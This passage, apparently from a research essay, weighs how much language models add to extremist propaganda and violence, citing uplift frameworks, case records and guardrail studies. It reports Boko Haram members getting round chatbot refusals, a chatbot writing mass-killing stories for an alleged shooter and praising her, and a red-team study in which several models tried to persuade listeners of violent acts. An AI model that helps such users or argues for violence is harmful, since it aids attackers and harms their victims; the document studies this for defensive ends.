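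In his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), Hall calls radicalisation by chatbots the hardest of the problems that generative AI creates for terrorism law, and recommends that the government consider a new offence based on race hatred. The offence would ban creating or possessing programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. It would not cover general-purpose models, because they aren't designed for that purpose. The ruling against Paladin similarly depended on the publisher's intention to help criminals. But prosecutors might struggle to prove what a program was designed for, since Hall says that terrorist chatbots already exist and that their makers present them as fun and satirical.

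## How much a model adds to what already exists

Anyone who reads a model's propaganda might otherwise have read a human's. Premise 4 is that a model adds materially to what books, websites and human writers already supply. To test it, we have to compare the world as it is with a world that has no such model. The difference in harm is the model's marginal uplift:

marginal uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

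The harm is "expected" because nobody knows in advance which texts will contribute to an attack, so each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Marginal uplift equals *H* if the harm is violence and the comparison is with a world in which no model writes extremist text.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-3's unselected articles raised agreement by 19 points compared with reading nothing, while the original human propaganda raised it by 23. For readers who would have seen the original, GPT-3's version was therefore about 4 points less persuasive. The 19 points count as uplift only for readers the original would not have reached.

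### Six steps for judging uplift

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for judging how much a model adds to a particular kind of misuse. The steps, adapted from computer security, were designed to compare open-weight models with whatever people would otherwise use, such as web search or a hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Musser's cost analysis, for example, did not cover existing defences or show that models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues consider such studies insufficient to show that a model makes society less safe, but not wrong.

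None of the seven studies was about extremist text. For that, the steps look like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A volunteer who translates Islamic State's magazines could save months by using a model, while a lone attacker with one manifesto to polish might save an afternoon.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Extremist attacks, and the texts that inspire attackers, are much older than language models, and the Buffalo attacker produced most of his manifesto by copying.
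3. Describe the existing defences. Some countries prosecute people who publish such texts, and platforms remove them. Kenneth Yeo explains in *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026) that platforms also share digital fingerprints of known extremist media, so that when one of them removes a file the others can find it. Yeo warns that a model can make many slightly different copies, which no longer match the fingerprint.
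4. Look for evidence of added harm. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), studied Islamic State's online networks and found little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda and translation had enlarged its audience, brought in recruits or led to violence. Such effects would be hard to observe, so this is only modest reassurance.
5. Ask how easily new defences could reduce the added harm. One candidate is the kind of warning described in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which told people that language models can sound confident and that somebody may have instructed them to persuade. It helped against political persuasion, but extremist channels are unlikely to display one.
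6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The main one here is whether people read more extremist text when there is more of it.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software, because automated tools for this already existed and defenders can use the models too. In their second example, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable added risk, because once someone has fine-tuned a model to depict a particular person, even a novice can use it on an ordinary laptop. Such an image harms its victim even if few people see it, whereas a manifesto does harm only through its readers. The risk a model adds by writing a manifesto therefore depends on how many people read it and who they are.

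The framework helps estimate *H*, but it has no method for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot settle whether a guardrail is worth having.

### A hundred times as many texts

For published text, the expected harm in a year is roughly:

harm = texts × readers per text × share of readers who are susceptible × added risk per susceptible reader

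The added risk is the increase in a susceptible reader's chance of committing an attack. This rearranges the earlier formula, *N* × *b* × *k*, to show the number of texts separately.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without a model, extremists publish 1,000 texts a year with 2,000 readers each. One reader in a hundred is susceptible, and reading a text adds 1 in 100,000 to a susceptible reader's risk of committing an attack. The texts then lead to an expected 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. Now suppose a model raises production a hundredfold.

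| Scenario | Texts | Readers per text | Total readings | Expected attacks a year | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 0.2 | |
| Model, total attention fixed | 100,000 | 20 | 2 million | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model, each new text finds 2,000 new readers | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 million | 20 | 19.8 |
| Model, each new text finds 20 new readers | 100,000 | about 40 on average | about 4 million | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

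If total attention is fixed, going from 1,000 texts to 100,000 adds no harm, because each text gets a hundredth of the readers. If every new text reaches its own niche or language community of 2,000 people, harm rises a hundredfold, but that would take 200 million readings a year, which is hard to believe of writing that most people avoid. Harm would still double if each new text reached only 20 people.

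A new extremist text can have 20 readers either because readers' total attention is fixed or because the text is written for a tiny niche. View counts therefore cannot show whether a large number of such texts does no harm or doubles the number of attacks. A researcher would also need to know what those readers would have read otherwise.

The same number of readings could also do more harm among people new to extremist writing, because the first manifesto someone reads probably changes them more than the fifty-first.

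### Supply and demand

The best-developed case that models add little or nothing comes from research on misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about generative AI were overblown. They disputed claims that the technology would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

"Misinformation Reloaded?" argues that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Extra supply would matter only if misinformation were scarce or some demand for it were unmet, and the paper finds no sign of either. Misinformation is free and abundant, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. They have the same access as everyone else, but they seek it out because they tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions.

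Propagandists could already have made their material look more professional, but they often don't bother because a crude version serves the purpose. Reliable news organisations can use AI too. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation. Later experiments suggest that larger models alone won't do this. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would move opinions only 1.6 points further, although two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training already differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions.

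Simon, Altay and Mercier were doubtful about personalisation because a tailored message still has to reach the person it was written for, and because targeted political advertising had shown small effects at best.

Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), after a run of elections in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They concluded that AI had mattered much less than people had predicted, and less than politicians' own willingness to lie. They also explained why mass persuasion is difficult. Communication researchers long ago abandoned the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" theory, in which messages directly change the opinions of a passive audience. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

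This is a strong case about elections, but part of it applies poorly to violence. Simon and Altay stress in *Generative AI and elections* that the people most susceptible to misinformation actively search for it. That is reassuring about a national election, which usually depends on so many voters that a small fringe reading misinformation hardly matters. It is rather worrying about violence, because an attack needs only one person, who probably belongs to that fringe.

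The point about abundance applies much better to people who search for extremist writing in a major language. They can already find more than they could ever read, and another thousand texts would mostly replace something equally extreme in their reading. That holds only if they don't want to read more of it than they do now, since even people with limited time could read more propaganda and watch less football.

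### Reaching readers

Even a text that people would want to read has to reach them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the six-step framework, made this point in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). They accepted that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create. But getting it into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and they thought AI did nothing to reduce that cost.

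An AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly affected the stock market in 2023. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing could have worked just as well. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue tick on Twitter, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

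*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates the cost of getting a message to voters and persuading them to accept it. A chatbot could do this for $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The total cost falls by roughly a quarter to a half, even though the writing itself costs almost nothing. The researchers did not think chatbots were yet a substantial threat to democracy, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to one, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

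Distribution has also become easier in some ways. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, describes how opportunities for distribution have expanded alongside cheap production. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that on platforms such as TikTok, where an algorithm chooses what people see, it matters little who made a video. An unknown propagandist may therefore need fewer followers than before, but so may everyone else who wants an audience, and extremists also have to get past moderators.

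Sceptics in terrorism studies reach a similar conclusion about machine-written propaganda. They accept that models make it faster and cheaper to produce, but doubt that it will recruit many more people. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Terrorists now compete for that attention with advertisers, spammers and the governments that oppose them, all of whom have the same tools. Adding low-quality propaganda to an internet already full of low-quality content may not achieve much. The sceptics also see radicalisation as a social process that technology can aid but rarely causes.

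Their argument is weakest for the private channels where sympathisers gather. Members have already chosen to follow the channel, and posting another text there takes almost no effort. The main limit is how much members want to read, rather than distribution or competition from filler.

Yeo describes how AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with digital tools, could reduce the effort of distributing extremist writing. They might search social media for vulnerable people, contact them through invented personas, befriend them and draw them into private groups. Human recruiters already do this, but it takes a lot of work. Muhammad Wanndy, a Malaysian who had joined Islamic State in Syria, became one of its most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia by winning people's trust on Facebook and Telegram.

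In the formula, agents like these would mainly raise the share of readers who are susceptible. If half the people they contacted were susceptible, instead of 1%, 40,000 readings would do as much harm as the 2 million in the invented example.

So far this is a forecast. Broekaert and Clarke quote Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, who said in 2025 that agents creating tens of thousands of accounts were "not so far away". Yeo knows of no organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. The agents would also need accounts that platforms did not close, and Yeo wants to stop them at that point by banning AI agents from contacting people unasked and having platforms link each account to a human being.

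### Languages and movements with little text

Some readers have little extremist writing to choose from, so the argument from abundance does not apply to them. In the early 2010s Aman Abdurrahman, an Indonesian extremist, translated al-Qaeda and Islamic State writings from Arabic into Indonesian while in prison. According to Yeo, the translations inspired many Indonesian radicals to pledge allegiance to Islamic State, and later inspired a Malaysian who attacked a police station. Aman influenced these people by making existing works readable to them, without adding any new ideas.

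This suggests that a shortage of text in the reader's own language can hold a movement back, and it shows that one translator could supply a whole region long before language models were useful. Those translations are still in circulation, so a model that translated the same works into Indonesian today would add little, though it could add much more in a language that has had no such translator.

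Simon and Altay concede that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect in a "data void", where few messages circulate, but they see no reason why it should do better there than content written by people. That reply is fair where both kinds of content exist, but weaker where nobody has written or translated anything. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

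A language may have few extremist texts because few of its speakers want them, in which case new translations would have few readers, or because its speakers are rarely online. The shortage is evidence of unmet demand only if people are looking for such texts, for example by struggling through them in a foreign language or asking others to translate them.

A new extremist movement has little for people to read. Its founder can write a manifesto without help, but a model could add the texts that normally accumulate over years, such as magazines, commentaries and answers to common objections. A few people could then look like an established movement, and a curious newcomer would have enough to read for months.

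### Small effects that add up

Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make propaganda only moderately more dangerous, but they warn that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects. If better content and more translations win even a handful of supporters, people could be killed.

Even a handful of new supporters can matter, since one may be enough for an attack. But their numbers compound only if they recruit others, and even then a small advantage stays small for a long time. In an example with invented numbers, a network of 1,000 supporters loses 10% of them every year and recruits the same number. If a model makes recruitment 10% more effective, the network grows by 1% a year and has about 1,105 members after ten years. If it makes recruitment 50% more effective, the network has about 1,630.

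A chatbot's effects on one person might also add up over many conversations. For someone who is radicalising alone, it could strengthen a grievance one evening and settle a doubt the next, while treating the person's plans as serious throughout. People who say that the material is already available often have in mind a single decisive text, which the reader could have found elsewhere. With a chatbot, no single answer would need to have much effect. If each of 200 exchanges raised the person's risk of violence by 0.5%, and none of the effects faded, the risk would end up 2.7 times as high.

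In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, more than half of the change in opinion disappeared within a month. Repetition does not always help either. Simon and Altay describe a study that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Advertisements cannot answer questions, and the voters had not asked to see them, so the study is weak evidence about someone who goes back to a chatbot every night. Nudges could plausibly accumulate, but neither the advertising study nor the persuasion experiments tested this on people who use chatbots that way.

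### A manifesto and a conversation

The argument that extremist material "is already online" is stronger when readers can find a close substitute for what a model would write. A new manifesto in English has many close substitutes, because older manifestos contain the same ideology and most readers would lose almost nothing by reading one of those instead.

An archive cannot offer a conversation about the reader's own life. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that conversations with several exchanges may be more persuasive than single messages, which agrees with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The closest substitute for a model is another person, such as a recruiter, a friend or somebody on a forum. Such people are harder to find than a text, are not always available, and may be police informers.

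Distribution is less of an obstacle when the user opens the chatbot, because nobody has to find that user. Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI would do little for disinformation, which has to reach many people, but they were more worried about voice-cloning scams, where one convincing call is enough. A chatbot's long conversation with one susceptible person is more like the scam.

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier speculated in a footnote about chatbots that form relationships with people. Two years later Simon and Altay gave the subject its own section in *Don't Panic Yet*. They doubt that such chatbots would be unusually persuasive, because there is little evidence that even long-term romantic partners change each other's political views, and because users remain aware that a chatbot is artificial. Simon and Altay accept that a chatbot might reinforce what its user already believes, but point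 out that this is very common in social life.

That argument gives good reason to doubt that chatbots will convert people to extremism, but little reason to doubt that they will harden the views of existing sympathisers, which is the more likely route from extremist text to violence. Partners seldom change each other's politics partly because people choose partners who already agree with them. The research that Simon and Altay cite describes such couples as confirming each other's worldview. A chatbot that did this for an extremist sympathiser could be dangerous without changing the person's mind. Most people also have relatives or colleagues who disagree with them, but an isolated user may not. Knowing that chatbots are artificial would not protect someone who was contacted by one of Yeo's agents under a human name.

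Private conversations with a chatbot don't support the claim about mass-produced manifestos, since they produce no manifesto. How much these conversations add varies greatly between users. Someone in a busy extremist chat group already has people who reply at all hours, so a chatbot would add little. It could add most for a sympathiser who has no such company. Convicted extremists with face-to-face contacts have been more dangerous than those radicalised online, and nobody yet knows whether a chatbot can have the same effect as those contacts.

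## What extremists have done with language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so extremists have had four years to use general-purpose chatbots. What they have done with them shows which of the early predictions have come true so far, but it cannot settle how much harm the models add, because nobody can observe the same four years without chatbots.

### Predictions and early results

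In 2022 Baele wrote that the cost of creating extremist content was "about to plummet". In 2024 Baele and Brace wrote that one person with a model could produce an entire magazine, or even a full-length ideological book, in a day. In *Generating Terror* (2024), Pack, Sulciner and colleagues thought that language models could help terrorists learn, plan and spread their message more efficiently. Hall was more concerned about conversation, and wrote in a line quoted by GNET that "the popularity of sex-chatbots is a warning" about what terrorist chatbots could do.

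By September 2025, extremists had experimented a good deal with AI but adopted little of it, according to a review of the public cases in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025). The review found little sign that extremist material online had surged, that propaganda was reaching new kinds of people, or that AI-made propaganda appealed to its audience more than older propaganda did. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that European security services saw the terrorist threat as persistent but not fundamentally transformed. Most of those reports came out in 2025, however, so they contain little evidence about the past year.

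The evidence varies a lot between uses:

| Use | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing new propaganda | Some examples, but no attacker's manifesto that courts or police have attributed to a model |
| Translating and reformatting old material | Several clear examples, mostly the work of supporters |
| Images and video | Well documented in several movements |
| Private conversation that feeds a user's beliefs | A few cases, one with extensive chat records; effect unproven |
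| Attack planning | Dozens of reported cases, and interviews with former militants |

### New propaganda and manifestos

Baele and Brace described five cases of extremist propaganda made with generative AI. Four consisted of images, audio or video. The fifth, Yannic Kilcher's 4chan bot, was mainly text, but Kilcher was not recruiting for a movement. They also reported that users of the same board later shared text from racist versions of Meta's Llama model. Machine-written extremist text exists, but few studies have measured how much. Wells cites an analysis that found AI-generated content of any kind in only about 2% of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

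EU reports have described the use of generative AI in extremist propaganda as unprecedented, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use*. But few people could use the technology before 2022, so almost any such use would be unprecedented. The European Commission's figures show 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, down from 120 in 2023. Attacks have many causes, so the fall does not prove that the propaganda was harmless, but there was no obvious wave of violence.

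The best-known attacker's manifesto that may have been machine-written comes from Pirkkala, Finland, where a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. Baumgartner (2025) recounts in *AI at the Centre* that the boy emailed the manifesto to a newspaper just before the attack. Wells writes that the boy used generative AI to draft it.

Police told reporters they had "no reason to doubt" that the boy wrote the manifesto, according to The Express Tribune's *Student stabs three girls in Finland* (2025). The manifesto reportedly mentioned ChatGPT as a help in planning the attack, according to AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Was Reportedly Used in Planning School Stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland*. MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, a news report shared by a police intelligence centre in Maryland, adds that police later found he had made hundreds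 of searches with AI, including some about how to injure people. The court convicted him of attempted murder but imposed no punishment, because psychiatrists had found that he was not criminally responsible. These accounts don't establish that a model wrote the manifesto, although he may well have had some help with the wording.

So there is no proof that any attacker has published a long manifesto written by a model. Such manifestos also seem rare in extremist propaganda generally, but this is less certain because a good one would be hard to recognise. An extremist who read the text before posting it would remove stray notes like those that revealed DC Weekly's use of a model.

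### Translation, transcription and audiobooks

Extremists have more clearly used models to spread existing material. Supporters of Islamic State have used AI to translate or repackage articles from *al-Naba*, its weekly newspaper. Baele and Brace describe others who used speech recognition to transcribe and translate Arabic recordings from one of the group's official media centres. Wells notes that most of this activity came from supporters rather than official accounts.

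In December 2025 the Guardian reported that someone had used an AI voice to turn *Siege* into an audiobook. The audiobook's creator had released similar recordings before. *Siege* collects newsletters that the American neo-Nazi James Mason wrote in the 1980s. In Counter Extremism Project's *Extremists are using AI voice cloning to supercharge propaganda* (2025), the analyst Joshua Fisher-Birch says the book encourages violence by people acting alone and is required reading in several neo-Nazi groups whose members have committed violent crimes.

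These cases are well documented, but they support only part of the argument about manifestos. The model added no ideology to *Siege*, since all the words in the audiobook were Mason's. A guardrail that stopped chatbots from writing new manifestos would therefore not have prevented it. The audiobook may have reached new listeners, such as people who would play a recording at work but never finish the book, but nobody has published evidence of how many there were or what they did next.

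### Images and video

Researchers have found far more AI-generated images than AI-generated essays, partly because many of the images are obviously synthetic. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), by Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, compares how four types of actor use AI: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and what researchers call nihilistic networks, which promote extreme violence with little or no ideology. All four used AI to make or edit images and videos, but for different purposes.

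The jihadist material mostly avoided gore, which might have alerted moderators, and human faces, which Salafi doctrine forbids people to depict. It favoured symbols familiar from official Islamic State propaganda, such as lions and horses, often set to religious chants. The extreme right used more jokes and popular culture. Some of its images mixed Christian and Nazi symbols. Others showed terrorists in cute or absurd scenes, often with the number of people they had killed written across the picture. Some of these images drew thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. The nihilistic networks also shared crude AI-generated memes.

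Macdonald and Czerwinsky's comparison shows convincingly that the same capability can carry different risks depending on who uses it. But they compared only content, so they cannot show how many viewers the images influenced or whether anyone became violent because of them.

The pictures of past attackers are probably the most worrying of these, because celebrating earlier killers is part of the pattern that later attackers follow. Extremists seem to prefer to make these tributes as pictures, which take a second to understand and are easy to pass off as a joke.

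### Private conversation

The most detailed record of a chatbot feeding a user's violent ideas concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight victims died, six of them children, as did the 18-year-old suspect. The husband of one victim is suing OpenAI, and in December 2026 a court unsealed a version of his complaint that contains long excerpts from the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. She and the chatbot had exchanged nearly 29,000 messages in a little over a year, according to *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (Associated Press, in the Irish Examiner, 2026).

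*ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (Seal, 2026) reports that the alleged shooter repeatedly asked ChatGPT for detailed stories about mass killings. ChatGPT wrote them, along with a screenplay in which she tortured and killed people. The complaint calls the chatbot "an encouraging co-conspirator". OpenAI had reviewed her account before the shooting but did not alert the police. A spokesperson called the attack an "unspeakable tragedy" and said the company was continuing its safety work.

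If the excerpts are accurate, they are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence that it caused the shooting. The victim's lawyers chose the excerpts to support a claim against OpenAI, and the suspect asked for the stories, so she was probably already preoccupied with violence. The case fits hardening much better than conversion. Unlike the Buffalo attacker, who had only an imagined audience, she had a chatbot that reportedly told her she would be worshipped.

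The case fits poorly with the argument about manifestos. A model did write a large amount of violent text at almost no cost, but only one person read it, and she had asked for it. The stories also seem to have no political programme, so most of them would fall outside Berger's definition of extremist content. A guardrail that screened only for ideology would not have blocked them.

### Attack planning and the counts of cases

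The largest body of evidence is on attack planning. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support. The researchers accept that many militants and sympathisers use AI to make propaganda, but they deliberately excluded it to focus on operations, so the twelve plots are not evidence for or against the claim that machine-written manifestos are dangerous.

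Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism or other mass violence in which people used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The organisation works with governments and technology companies against terrorist activity online. Its count is a useful measure of how often chatbots turn up in investigations.

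The figure for deaths includes everyone who died in an attack linked to AI, whether or not the AI made any difference. For example, Tech Against Terrorism has highlighted the Delhi bombing of November 2025 and found that the cell behind it had used ChatGPT for research, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). But the chief accused had reportedly used YouTube as well, and nobody knows how many people would have died if he had used only YouTube.

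The number of cases can also rise without any increase in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police uncover 40 plots a year and half the plotters ask chatbots about their plans, as they do about everything else. A tracker would record 20 cases, even if every plot would have gone ahead in the same way with a search engine. If chatbot use among plotters then rose to 80%, the tracker would record 32. Documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Wells had predicted that such cases would become more common simply because more people were using chatbots. To show that AI made plots more dangerous, researchers would have to compare them with similar plots that did not involve it, and neither ICCT's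 count nor Tech Against Terrorism's includes such plots.

### The Boko Haram interviews

The strongest evidence that extremists have used AI comes from Nigeria. In summer 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. Interviewees told her that they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

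According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of the group's rival factions had set up specialist AI units. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders in person, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Ordinary fighters generally had no direct access, so they passed questions to commanders or the AI units, who put them to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other models and sent back the answers. When a model refused, trained users often found a way around it.

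A year earlier, a GNET article had described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". Researchers had mostly been studying what extremists posted online, and Boko Haram's AI units did not post the questions they asked language models. Finding few signs of AI use in public posts is therefore poor evidence that extremists rarely use it.

The interviews are also limited evidence, because former members may exaggerate what their group could do and 27 people cannot represent all its fighters. Members of two hostile factions gave similar accounts, which makes those accounts more credible. They described practical gains in weapons and tactics, but the study includes no measurement of those gains and no claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports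 that the former fighters also mentioned propaganda. But the main findings concern operations, so even an organisation with dedicated staff, paid accounts and foreign trainers does not seem to have made mass-produced text its priority.

### Why propaganda has changed so slowly

Extremists have been surprisingly slow to use chatbots for propaganda. Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose theory Broekaert and Clarke discuss, argues that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. Chatbots fit that description very well.

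Wells looked for an explanation by comparing extremists with organised criminals, who had quickly taken up AI for fraud, fake identities and sexual images. He considered three obstacles and doubted all of them. Many AI tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill cannot explain much. Moderators are unlikely to be stopping most AI-generated propaganda, since so much ordinary propaganda gets through. Ageing leaders may resist new methods, but some long-established criminal groups with similar hierarchies adopted AI anyway. Ideology, which hardly restrains criminals, may have held extremists back instead, or they may have been content with the methods they had.

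Baele and Brace had already described two hazards that explain why ideology would matter. First, a preacher or theorist who secretly publishes a model's work risks losing his legitimacy and authority if his followers find out. Second, a group that relies too heavily on synthetic material may seem inauthentic, even to followers who do not care who wrote any particular text. A fraudster faces neither hazard because he needs to fool each victim only once.

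Baele and Brace, like CREST, therefore expected groups to keep human authors for their most important texts, and the record fits this fairly well. Islamic State's supporters have used AI more than its official outlets have, and al-Qaeda has hardly used it for propaganda at all. The far right, which has fewer recognised authorities to embarrass, has used it more. In an apparent exception, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in 2024, but Wells found that the bulletins did not become an established method.

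These hazards also help explain why extremists have used models in some ways more than others. A translation or an audiobook has the authority of an author whom followers already accept. Followers do not seem to mind obviously fake pictures, like those that far-right accounts shared during the Dublin riots of November 2023, because nobody takes them for someone's considered views. Neither hazard applies to attack planning, because followers don't see the model's answer. Both hazards are greatest for a new manifesto, because its readers expect the author to believe what it says.

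This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because we would see the same thing if extremists were publishing machine-written texts and hiding their origin well. It may also become less true. Baele and Brace expected groups that were losing ground or resources to take more risks with AI, and followers who use chatbots every day may stop thinking less of a leader who uses them too.

In 2023 a technical support group for Islamic State followers circulated an Arabic guide to using generative AI securely, and ICCT reports that jihadist groups now give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on using AI. Extremists can also learn from criminals. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that cybercriminals still make the most sophisticated use of AI, but that the boundary between them and extremists is eroding.

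## What guardrails prevent and what they miss

Premise 5 is that guardrails would prevent a good part of the harm that models add. A refusal prevents harm only if the model detects that it should refuse the request and the user does not get the same text elsewhere. Researchers have measured how often models refuse, mostly for requests about planning attacks, but they have far less evidence about what people do after a refusal.

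### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out a few "red-line principles" that apply wherever people use the models. The models should never facilitate terrorism or other violence, and OpenAI will not allow anyone to use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a more specific rule from February 2025 against models contributing to "extremist agendas that promote violence". The rule was in the top tier, so neither users nor companies building products on the model could switch it off. It allowed neutral, factual discussion of extremist groups and lawful uses such as satire.

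OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, one of them harm minimisation, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found that the red-line principles were unchanged and that the order in which a model should obey OpenAI, developers and users was fundamentally the same.

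The Spec covers the model's behaviour, while OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover the customer's. In them, OpenAI promises people freedom to "explore, debate, and create", but says that it monitors use and that anyone who breaks the rules or gets round the safeguards may lose access. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibits content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

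These rules separate promoting extremism from discussing it. The distinction is easy to apply to a recruitment leaflet or an essay on the history of *Mein Kampf*. Fiction is harder, because a novelist may need a character's manifesto to be convincing, and propaganda can itself be a novel, as *The Turner Diaries* was. People who write replies to propaganda or train moderators may need realistic samples of it. A translation of an article from Islamic State's newspaper would read the same whether an analyst or a supporter asked for it. The model often has only the user's account of what the text is for.

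The emphasis on violence fits premise 3, but it leaves out some of what Berger calls extremist, such as a demand to deport everyone of a certain faith. OpenAI's separate rule against hateful content about protected groups would probably cover such a demand.

Other harmful texts contain no extremist content. In *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, Blazakis (2026) warns that models could help terrorists raise money by quickly writing personalised, culturally tailored appeals. An appeal on behalf of widows and orphans would look like an ordinary charity appeal. A host could identify it only by knowing something about the account or where the money was going.

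### Whether models agree to persuade

A rule works only if the model follows it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, is the best test of this for persuasion. It measured whether models would try to persuade someone of a harmful idea, regardless of whether they would succeed.

The researchers used 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts. The harmful acts were physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture. The researchers told each model to persuade a listener, played by GPT-4o, to accept a statement. The listener's belief in the statement started at 20 or lower on a scale from 0 to 100. Each conversation lasted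 three rounds, and GPT-4o also judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

To check this automatic judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The judge agreed with their majority label 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on the harmful topics. The sample left out outright refusals, which are easy to recognise, so these figures are for the harder cases. The choice of judge made little difference. When five different models judged the same conversations, the share of harmful topics on which GPT-4o attempted persuasion ranged from 56% to 65%.

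Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the clearly harmful ones, their first replies varied widely:

| Model | First reply on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| o3, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet | Almost always refused |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused on some subjects, such as human trafficking; attempted persuasion on more than 15% of topics in others |
| Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempted persuasion on about 30% |
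| Qwen3-32b | Often neither refused nor argued for the act |
| GPT-4o | Attempted persuasion on a majority |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Attempted persuasion across most subjects |

More capable models were not reliably safer. Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion more often than the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet, and the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B was among the most cautious. Kowal and colleagues concluded that the harmful attempts clearly broke the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies already had suitable rules that their models did not always follow.

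GPT-4o tried to persuade the listener on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, but refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts. OpenAI had evidently done much more to stop the model from helping with crimes than to stop it from encouraging them.

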